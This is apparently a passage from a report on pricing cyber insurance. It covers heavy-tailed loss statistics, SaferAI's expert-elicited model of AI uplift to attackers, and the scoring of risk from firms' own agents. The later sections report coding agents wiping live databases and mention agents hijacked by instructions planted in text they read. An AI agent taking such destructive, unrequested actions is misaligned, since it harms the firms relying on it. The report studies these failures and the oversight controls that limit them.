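Henderson and colleagues provide newer evidence from insurance claims between 2020 and 2024, but they measured event size by number of victims, not by money. Among more than 150 events that struck at least two organisations, an event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely. This corresponds to a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4 for the number of victims per shared event, which a later step models separately.

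### How the body and tail have moved

The body and the tail can change at different times and in different directions. The shift towards smaller losses that Eling and colleagues found in Advisen's data came mainly after 2003. They also estimated ξ in successive two-year windows and found that the tail of financial losses became lighter after 2015, although it stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite mean. Over the same period, the tail for the number of accounts or records affected became heavier. A forecaster who used the number of records to track financial losses would therefore have got the direction of the tail's change wrong.

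The lighter tail may reflect a real improvement, but the researchers warn that it could also come from changes in which incidents the database includes. The average recorded loss rose from $14.7 million in 2011–2015 to $24.9 million in 2016–2021, even as the tail got lighter. That rise is weak evidence of a trend, because a single large loss can shift the average substantially.

### The dispute over infinite means

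Losses can have an infinite mean even when every single loss is finite. The average then never settles, however many losses the forecaster collects, because a loss large enough to shift it always arrives eventually. In a simple example from Chen and Wang, dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result below 2 half the time, yet the mean of the results is infinite.

Real losses have a limit, since a firm can't pay out more than it owns and no incident can destroy more wealth than exists. Chen and Wang accept this objection to infinite-mean models but argue that such models often fit the available data better. They also point out that a finite average in the data doesn't rule these models out, since every finite set of losses has one.

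A forecaster can build the limit into the model by capping or truncating losses. A cap counts every loss above some amount M as M. Truncation treats losses above M as impossible and spreads their probability over the smaller ones, which gives a lower mean than capping. Either method makes the mean finite, but Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. To show why, the table gives the amount that claims above $500,000 contribute to the average of all claims in the portfolio, under the same assumptions as before.

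| Cap on a single loss | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.9 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $51,000 | $64,000 | $70,000 |
| $100 million | $55,000 | $95,000 | $132,000 |
| $1 billion | $55,000 | $113,000 | $191,000 |
| $10 billion | $55,000 | $127,000 | $265,000 |
| None | $55,000 | $175,000 | infinite |

At ξ = 0.5, a high cap on losses makes no practical difference to the mean. At ξ = 1.1, raising the cap from $100 million to $10 billion doubles the mean to $265,000, so half of it comes from the parts of losses above $100 million. The portfolio would have a loss that large only about once in 28 years, so the insurer can't estimate the mean from experience, even though the cap makes it finite. The mean is nearly as hard to estimate at ξ = 0.9, so whether ξ is just below or just above 1 matters less than the dispute suggests.

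The first row is more reassuring because, if every policy has a $5 million limit, the insurer's average payout on large claims varies by only about a third across the three values of ξ. Uncertainty about ξ matters mainly to the insured firms, which bear the losses above their limits, and to anyone who sells cover for very large losses.

The one-in-1,000 loss stays finite at every value of ξ, and capping losses far above that level doesn't change it. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranking losses over methods based on averages whenever the mean could be infinite. For the same reason, an insurer whose losses have a very heavy tail can rely more on an exceedance curve than on an expected loss.

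Very heavy tails can reverse the usual benefit of pooling different risks. Peters and colleagues modelled a portfolio spread equally over five business sectors and calculated the threshold that its total quarterly loss would exceed only with a small fixed probability. This threshold was 55% to 87% higher than the average of the thresholds for the individual sectors.

### How an error in ξ becomes a wrong price

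Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of each claim in the portfolio between $5 million and $20 million. With the assumed p and β, its expected cost is about $0.4 million a year if ξ is 0.5, $2.5 million if it is 0.9, and $4.1 million if it is 1.1. A reinsurer that set its price assuming ξ = 0.5 when ξ was actually 1.1 would collect about a tenth of what it needed. It might not notice for years, because even at ξ = 1.1 a claim above $5 million would occur only about once every 21 months.

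Peters and colleagues measured the same problem with Advisen losses. They doubted many of the largest entries, since billion-dollar losses are often rounded and companies may never pay the full amount a court awards. They used a trimmed Hill estimator, which removes a chosen number of the largest losses and counts the largest remaining one again for each loss removed. This treats every removed loss as at least that large, much as an insurer treats a claim that reached its policy limit. With the top claim removed, the estimate for the five claims in the earlier example is 0.85 whether the clerk typed $5 million or $50 million.

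They then calculated the most that a risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay to insure losses up to 10% of its wealth. Trimming cut that premium by up to 86% for finance and insurance companies and by up to 99.6% for public administration. In finance, the estimate of ξ fell below 1 as soon as they removed any losses. In public administration and two other sectors, the estimate stayed high for some settings and remained unstable.

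These cuts show how much premiums depend on a few records, but they don't show that the lower premiums are right. Some of the largest losses are real, and a model that omits or understates them will underprice the next one. It is better to check the records than to trust or trim them all. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest losses in their data, complaint by complaint. An insurer with about eight large claims a year could easily do the same.

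### What agents could change

None of these studies separates out losses caused by agents, so claims about how agents affect loss size still rest on reasoning rather than data. Agents could change the body of the distribution, the share of claims above the threshold, or ξ.

The body of the loss distribution would shift if agents changed the cost of a typical incident. An agent that copies files within minutes may take more data before anyone notices, which would make ordinary losses larger. If agents make it worthwhile to attack very small firms, they would add many small losses and lower the median.

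The share of claims above the threshold would rise if agents often had broad permissions. The same mistaken command might cost $50,000 when an agent can reach one department's files and $1 million when it has company-wide administrator rights. If 10% of the portfolio's claims, instead of 5%, exceeded $500,000, the one-in-1,000 loss at ξ = 0.5 would rise from $4.1 million to $5.9 million.

ξ would change only if the way losses compound changed. Suppose an incident spreads in stages, the loss doubles at each stage, and the incident has a fixed chance of reaching the next stage before anyone stops it. If that chance is 30%, ξ is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.58. If it is 50%, ξ is 1 and the mean loss is infinite. Agents could raise the chance by acting faster than staff can respond, or by collecting new passwords as they go. Automatic shut-offs could lower it, and a firm limit on what an agent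 may spend would cap some losses.

A higher average loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean a heavier tail. If agents doubled the cost of every incident, the mean, the threshold and β would all double, but ξ would stay the same. Starting from ξ = 0.5, the one-in-10,000 loss would rise from $13.3 million to $26.6 million. If ξ rose to 0.9 instead, most claims would be about the same size as before, but the one-in-10,000 loss would be $89.7 million. An insurer that tracked only its average claim would quickly notice that costs had doubled, but might miss the rise in ξ for years.

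A minority of claims can make up most of the largest ones if its tail is heavier. Suppose one claim in ten is caused by an agent, and that these claims have a ξ of 0.9 while the rest have 0.5, with everything else equal. Agents would then account for about 85% of the claims above $100 million. Total losses can also be disastrous even if no single loss is extreme, as in the model in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), where the danger comes from the number of victims.

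Fitting a separate ξ to agent-caused claims would be premature. Even with thousands of Advisen losses, Malavasi and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically between one model for all kinds of incident and a separate model for each, because the extreme losses obscured the differences. Until it has far more data, the insurer can give agent-caused claims the same ξ as ordinary ones and recalculate the results with higher values of ξ.

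## Adjusting for attackers who use agents

The portfolio's 154 expected claims are based on 2025 data, so they already reflect attackers' use of AI that year. To forecast next year's claims, the insurer also needs to estimate the uplift from the better agents attackers have gained since. New claims will eventually show this uplift, but too late to set next year's premiums. The most detailed alternative to waiting is a model from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It breaks an attack into parts and uses expert judgement to estimate how much AI helps with each one.

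### An attack as a product of four numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

This is the earlier compound model with frequency split into three parts. The split is useful because AI could raise frequency by drawing in new criminals, letting existing ones attack more often, or making each attempt more likely to work. AI could also raise severity by making successful attacks more damaging.

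SaferAI built a version of the model for each of nine scenarios: invoice fraud by an amateur using phishing, data theft with bought passwords, theft of passwords for resale, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of a smaller power utility, sabotage of a larger one, and state espionage. It chose realistic scenarios that had many precedents and seemed likely to change with AI.

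Each scenario starts from a baseline in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate that about 700 criminal groups rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of them are professional teams of around ten people. They assume that 40% of those teams attack firms of the right size, that 40% of that subset both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten teams, and they assume each team makes 200 attempts a year.

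To estimate the probability of success, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting in or moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds. The five hardest have baseline probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. Four easier ones reduce this to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay. The expected harm is

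10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

That is about 128 successful attacks a year worldwide. As a check, the researchers calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which they considered plausible. But most of the inputs are rough. The number of teams alone could be from 1 to 40. An insurer should therefore use only the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, rather than the dollar total, because the ratio is less sensitive to errors in the baseline.

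### From test scores to success rates

Murray and colleagues' model uses two benchmarks to measure how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate, so the researchers asked experts to estimate how the two are related. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how the question is posed. Experts assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then estimate, for example, the chance that a gang with full access to that AI could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for harder and harder tasks.

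A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, holds the answers together. The benchmark scores are at the top, and every other factor depends on one of them. If B is the relevant score and s₁, s₂ and so on are successes at each step,

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

The vertical bar means "given", so each expert estimates the chance of one step given that the previous step worked. A forecaster can calculate the harm from an AI that doesn't exist yet by setting a higher score, which changes every factor that depends on it.

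Some of the links are weak. For example, the model uses Cybench to predict the size of ransom payments, mainly because that benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each benchmark task, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. There were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, puts the cost of a single scenario at $10,000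 and the time at eight weeks, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms.

The researchers also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and had it answer the same kinds of questions. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of results. Drawing from one expert at a time matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts by each. If one expert predicts 10 gangs making 200 attempts each and another predicts 40 gangs making 500 each, their totals are 2,000 and 20,000 attempts, which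 average 11,000. Averaging each factor first would give 25 × 350 = 8,750, which is too low.

### Small gains that multiply

The table shows the most likely values for ransomware against small firms. The baseline comes from the researchers and the other two columns from the simulated experts. "Current" means the best AI of late 2025, and "saturated" means an AI that can solve even the hardest benchmark tasks in the model.

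| Factor | No AI | Current | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking teams | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per team per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

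Each factor in the "current" column is at most about a fifth above its baseline, but multiplying the changes together gives roughly 2.3 times the baseline harm. In the saturated case, the same calculation gives about 5.4 times. Both multiples are rough because they use only the most likely values and leave out ransom payments, whereas the full simulation uses the whole range of each estimate. They still show why a forecaster can't dismiss AI's effect just because AI helps attackers only a little at each step.

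Expected harm was higher with current AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the phishing scenario. The largest factor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the width of their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. A baseline range of 0 to 50 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 15. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean drops to 10 and harm appears to fall by a third.

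The overall ranges are extremely wide. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates imply a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with current AI, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with saturated AI.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, and they disagreed more when the questions described more capable AI. Their estimates of probabilities varied less, which may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. That also limits how much harm can grow through higher success rates. Raising the baseline success rate from 6.4% to 100% would multiply successful attacks by about 16, while the number of attempts has no such limit.

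The simulated experts' probability estimates came within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. An insurer that used only the simulated estimates would therefore get a more optimistic forecast than human experts would give, though neither group's estimates have a track record.

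*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap, easy to audit and fast enough to keep up with changing threats. These advantages matter when a human study takes two months. But when one model plays all five roles, their opinions are not independent, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

### An objection to multiplying factors

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien argued that asking experts directly about total damage would be better. He pointed out that many attackers would switch to a very profitable method, and that defenders would spend more once losses grew. A model that treats the factors as independent and defences as fixed leaves out both reactions.

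SaferAI agreed that the model's biggest drawback is probably that it is static, because a single number of attempts per attacker doesn't capture how behaviour might change after a first attack. But SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier. If experts give only a total, it is also hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or were imagining different attacks. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, the modellers' own assumptions are hiding the real uncertainty. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, which seems right. An insurer can do this with little effort by asking its own specialists for a total before showing them the model's result.

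### Why the "current" case is out of date

The "current" case assumes an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5% of BountyBench, as an older OpenAI system did. The researchers had no BountyBench results for newer models, so they thought they had probably underestimated the uplift even for late 2025.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a review of Anthropic's documents on the model, Mythos saturated all existing tests of offensive cyber ability. The forecasting model's "saturated" case therefore now better describes what the best AI can do.

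Progress has also outpaced forecasts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. If capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would grow about eightfold between October 2025, when SaferAI last ran its simulations, and December 2026.

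A saturated benchmark can't measure further progress, so SaferAI's model gives the same result for an AI that barely solves the hardest task and for one that is far more capable. To forecast beyond this point, SaferAI would need harder tests and new estimates.

The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. If only a share a of attacks use it, and it multiplies the harm from those attacks by U, the average multiplier is 1 + a × (U − 1). If U is 5.4, the rough figure for saturated AI, and a quarter of attacks use it, harm would be 2.1 times the no-AI baseline.

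### What the claims show

SaferAI has not yet tested its model against real incidents and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Insurance claims offer a partial test. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that the overall frequency of Coalition's claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. The exception was business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox. Those claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026.

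The exception fits the model's finding that phishing gets the largest uplift from current AI. Email compromise used to require people to write the messages, steal passwords, get into inboxes and search them for anything valuable, but Woods explains that AI can increasingly do all of this. He sees growing evidence that automation contributed to the rise, but doesn't say how much. One of his examples, an AI-enabled phishing service called EvilTokens, appeared only in February 2026, so it can't explain why the rise began in 2025.

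The stable total is harder to reconcile with the model's predictions for other attacks. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's claims were 3% more frequent in 2025 than in 2024, while the average loss fell by 19%, so losses per policy fell by about 17% in a year when AI improved quickly.

There are several possible explanations. Criminals may not yet have been using the best AI available, or firms may have improved their defences, which the model holds constant. Coalition also credits its clients' security and its own fast response to incidents, so uninsured firms may have fared worse. The claims suggest that an insurer shouldn't apply the model's multiples to all its claims, but they don't show that agents had no effect, because losses might have fallen further without agents.

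### The work that people still do

*Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) describes JADEPUFFER, a campaign in which an AI agent surveyed the victim's systems, stole passwords, moved between machines and carried out the extortion. A person still chose the target, as people did in the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025.

Choosing a target may take only minutes, so it doesn't limit growth much. SaferAI's human experts pointed to harder obstacles. To join an established ransomware operation, a gang may need money and contacts. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the gang's name. Some experts replied that newcomers could avoid these obstacles by using old, freely available ransomware code, but others doubted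 that an unknown gang would be credible. More attacks also attract more police attention.

The victim also limits how much an attacker can extort. A firm with $20 million in revenue can't pay a $50 million ransom, however skilled the attacker. Whether it pays at all may depend on its backups, its insurer and company policy. The experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

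The remaining manual work limits how much agents can increase the number of attacks. Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 hours, of which 80 are technical work and 20 are spent on recruiting, negotiating and laundering money. If agents cut the technical work to 8 hours, the attack takes 28 hours, and the gang can carry out about 3.6 times as many. Even if the technical work took no time, the gang could carry out only five times as many.

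The limit could rise suddenly. William Altman of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, told Snape that ransomware used to require a team, and that paying the team restricted which victims were worth attacking. If an attack on a small firm brings in $2,000 on average and costs $5,000 in labour, it isn't worth attempting, even if the cost falls to $3,000. At $500, thousands of small firms become worthwhile targets. Altman called this "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses." Because the rise could be sudden, several years of low losses in the portfolio would be poor evidence that the next year's losses will be low.

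### Adjusting the portfolio

The insurer starts with 154 claims and $17.9 million in expected losses. Suppose 31% of the claims, or about 48, are business email compromise, with an average loss of $30,000. A 30% rise in these claims would add about 14, increasing total claims by 9% but expected losses by only $430,000, or 2%. For comparison, Coalition reports an average loss of $269,000 for ransomware.

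However, a stolen inbox can lead to a larger loss. Coalition (2026) found that 52% of its claims for funds transfer fraud, in which a victim sends money to a criminal, began with email compromise. Email compromise and transfer fraud together made up 58% of incidents. If email compromise is 31%, transfer fraud is the other 27%, or about 42 of the portfolio's claims, and about 22 of those would have started in an inbox. If those 22 also rise by 30%, the insurer gets six or seven more claims. At an assumed $150,000 each, these would add nearly $1 million, more than twice as much as the extra email compromises.

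The insurer can use SaferAI's model for ransomware. The insurer's 2025 claims already include the effect of that year's AI, so it should apply the ratio of the saturated case to the current one, about 2.4, rather than the full multiple of 5.4. The table assumes that 15 of the 154 claims are ransomware, at Coalition's average cost.

| Assumption | Claims | Expected loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
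| Baseline | 154 | $17.9 million | |
| Email compromise rises 30% | 168 | $18.3 million | +2% |
| Related transfer fraud rises 30% too | 175 | $19.3 million | +8% |
| Ransomware only: all attackers have saturated AI | 172 | $23.3 million | +31% |
| Ransomware only: a quarter of attacks use it | 158 | $19.2 million | +8% |

The third and fourth rows have nearly the same number of claims, but losses increase about four times as much in the fourth. An insurer that tracked only its claim count would miss this difference. The example uses the third row as its central estimate, because actual claims support at least the rise in email compromise, and uses the fourth as a stress test.

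The central estimate adds about 21 claims, with an average loss of about $67,000, assuming agents caused the whole rise. The number of agent-caused incidents would be higher, because agents also carry out attacks that people would otherwise have done by hand. Those incidents are already among the 154, so reclassifying them as agent-caused doesn't change the total.

If the 30% rise occurred only in the last quarter of 2025, the average for that year already includes a quarter of it, so staying at the new level would add about 10 email compromise claims in the next year, not 14. The example uses the full 30% because Woods reports that the rise continued in 2026.

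### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use AI too, and some insurers expect them to benefit more. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) quotes Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, as saying that "the good guys are holding a lot more of the cards". He argues that the alarming results for the Mythos model came from tests against systems with no defences, and that criminals can't build such a model themselves. He expects phishing to get a little easier but considers an AI attack that brings down a major cloud provider extremely unlikely.

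His point about defences has some support. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks but, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed all of AISI's attack simulations. That greatly weakens the idea that AI struggles with long attacks, but doesn't show how the model would perform against an alert security team. Williamson's point about building a model is less persuasive, because criminals only need access to one.

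Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them, two skills that public debate often confuses. It found a large jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear, because organisations with access to Mythos reported many more flaws but had also spent far more on looking for them. The review also notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and caused no catastrophe when it was released. That is reasonable evidence against immediate disaster, but not against a gradual rise in claims, which could take months to appear in the data.

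Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that faster discovery could create widespread risk if repairs can't keep up. Once a developer releases a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw while customers are still installing the update. In April, Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

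A firm's exposure to attack depends heavily on how quickly it installs fixes. Suppose ten serious flaws a year affect a firm, it installs each fix after 30 days, and criminals need 7 days to build a working attack. The firm is exposed for 23 days per flaw, or 230 flaw-days a year. If AI doubles the number of flaws found and lets criminals build an attack in one day, exposure rises to 20 × 29 = 580 flaw-days, about 2.5 times as much. But if the firm also uses AI to install fixes within 5 days, exposure falls to 20 × 4 = 80 flaw-days, about a third of the original level.

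The same AI could therefore make one client much safer and another much riskier. Chubb reports that after a break-in, malware with built-in AI agents can compromise several systems within minutes, which leaves staff almost no time to step in. Firms with automatic defences may cope, but those that rely on someone reading an alert the next morning probably won't.

An insurer can allow for these differences by asking clients how quickly they install critical fixes and whether their systems can isolate an infected machine automatically. It can then apply a larger uplift to slower clients. This works for attacks that exploit software flaws, but quick patching does little to prevent email compromise when the attacker logs in with a stolen password.

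## Adjusting for agents that organisations run themselves

A firm that runs its own agents faces losses from attackers and also from the agents themselves, which can do damage from inside its systems. Fast patching does little to prevent that damage.

An agent holds valid credentials, so its actions can look legitimate to security software. It can act faster than staff can respond, and it reads emails, web pages and other text that an attacker may have written. It can also take irreversible steps, such as sending a payment. Snape reports in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that CyberCube calls agents a "privileged execution layer". These features also complicate insurance, because contracts usually require a security event. According to Carrier Management, Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla AI, told Reuters that the harder cases have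 no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Some of these losses may therefore never become claims.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 199 reported incidents that resulted from an agent's own choice of action. Of the 72 that did harm in the real world, 62 involved no attacker, and only two involved instructions planted in text the agent read. But 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers demonstrated on commercial products involved an attacker. A forecaster who relied on demonstrations would therefore overestimate the share of harmful incidents that involve an attacker. Public reports probably understate hijacking, though, because stolen data is harder to notice than a deleted database.

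### Four factors behind a loss

The expected yearly loss from one deployment is

expected loss = A × h × m × V.

A is the number of actions a year that could do serious harm, and h is the probability that any one of them is harmful. The third factor, m, is the probability that nothing stops a harmful action in time. V, the value within reach, is the average loss when a harmful action goes through. The frequency of incidents is A × h × m, and their severity is V.

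Only a small share of an agent's actions belongs in A. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200,000 actions a year would take about 1,600 irreversible ones. The figure covers one company's customers, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic's own model classified them. An insurer should therefore ask for a client's logs where it can.

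The best evidence on h comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt 96 of the reported incidents as test scenarios. In one incident, a coding agent wiped a company's live database. The researchers built one version where running the software's tests would erase live data, and another where the tests used a temporary database. Comparing the two shows whether the shared database caused the harm. Across all the scenarios, five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it.

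To get h, a forecaster has to multiply these percentages by the chance that an action in ordinary work meets a hazard, because every run in the first group contained one. Nobody has measured that chance. If one deletion in 10,000 meets a hazard and the agent then makes the mistake 25% of the time, h is 1 in 40,000.

Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. An insurer would therefore learn more from checking whether a client's test and live systems share a database than from asking which model the client uses.

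### Autonomy, permissions and backups

Greater autonomy raises A, because an agent that doesn't wait for people gets more done. It also raises m, because people have fewer chances to step in. Wider permissions raise A by making more harmful actions possible, and raise V by putting more data and money within reach. Backups lower V if the agent can't delete them too.

These factors multiply, so a setting that is harmless in one firm can be dangerous in another. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval for their coding agents' commands on machines that also held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in live systems, but the firm lost nothing because both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them. Either the missing approvals or the live credentials alone would have been much less worrying. An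 insurer that asks about each only separately would miss the risk of the combination.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found real harm in 8% of records involving agents that needed approval for their actions and 54% of records involving fully autonomous agents, but warns that this comparison doesn't identify an effect of autonomy. Only two of the approval records came from a real attack or accident. The rest were weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, which rarely involve harm. The paper also warns that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

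### When people approve everything

Human approval lowers m only if people read what they approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching the work. Watching may be enough to correct a badly written report, but it wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database in nine seconds.

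Hyrax reports that users who see approval requests accept 97% of them. In a test it describes, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

In August 2026 Anthropic made such a classifier the default for many of its customers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic sells the product, so others need to check its test results. If the results are accurate, the change lowers m for each action but raises the number of actions, and the net effect on losses depends on which changes more.

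An attentive reviewer could do much better than the testers did. Wang and colleagues simulated a user who approved only actions that the task called for, and none of the five models did any harm in 135 runs. The simulated user never got tired, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what review can achieve than to a forecast. One model also finished a smaller share of its tasks with approval (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234).

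### One deployment, with and without approval

Suppose a haulage company's agent clears out old data. The following inputs are assumptions. The agent makes 2,000 deletions a year, and h is 1 in 40,000, as in the earlier calculation. Automatic checks stop half of the harmful deletions, and one that gets through costs $400,000, mostly in lost business. Without human approval, the expected loss is

2,000 × (1 ÷ 40,000) × 0.5 × $400,000 = $10,000 a year.

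The table shows how approval and backups change the result if reviewers catch the stated share of the harmful deletions that automatic checks miss.

| Arrangement | Incidents per 1,000 years of operation | Loss per incident | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 25 | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval, reviewer catches 13.6% | 21.6 | $400,000 | $8,640 |
| Approval, reviewer catches 90% | 2.5 | $400,000 | $1,000 |
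| No approval, backup the agent can't reach | 25 | $40,000 | $1,000 |

If each approval takes two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, reviewing all 2,000 deletions costs $4,000 a year. This is worthwhile if the reviewer is attentive, which saves $9,000, but not if the reviewer performs like the testers, which saves only $1,360. An insurer that gives a discount for "human approval" without asking how many requests each reviewer handles could be rewarding a control that prevents little loss.

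The separate backup reduces the expected loss as much as the attentive reviewer does, but it leaves the company with ten times as many incidents as the reviewer would. If the backup cut the loss below the portfolio's $10,000 minimum, the incidents would no longer be counted. Backups can't recover a payment or make leaked data secret again, so for those actions the company has to rely on lowering h or m.

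### Scoring a log of the agent's actions

Insurers rarely know these factors for a particular client. Xu and colleagues propose estimating them from the agent's traces, which are records of everything it did during each task. They call this method trace-economic underwriting.

The method first gives each action a score:

score = irreversibility × (w₁ × reach + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution).

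Irreversibility ranges from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion, with 0.7 for a reversible deletion and 0.9 for a completed payment. Reach reflects how many files, services or people the action affects. Uncertainty reflects how unsure the agent is about the action, timing reflects when in the task the action occurs, and attribution reflects how clearly someone could prove from the log that the agent caused a loss. The weights, w₁ to w₄, depend on the type of work. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, reading a file always scores zero.

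The score for the whole task, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest actions, so one dangerous step can outweigh many safe ones. The method converts R into a probability of failure:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

It then estimates the size of the loss from the customer's assets and the type of work, and subtracts whatever the policy wouldn't pay. The premium is the expected loss plus a charge for the worst cases.

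In one example, an agent repairs some code and updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081, and the database update scores 0.621. R comes to 0.29, which gives a 22% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is about $18,327, so the premium is

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324.

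Few firms would pay that much to insure a ten-step task. The 22% comes from the constants 3 and 6, which Xu and colleagues chose as defaults. An insurer would have to replace them with values fitted to real failures.

### How well the scoring works

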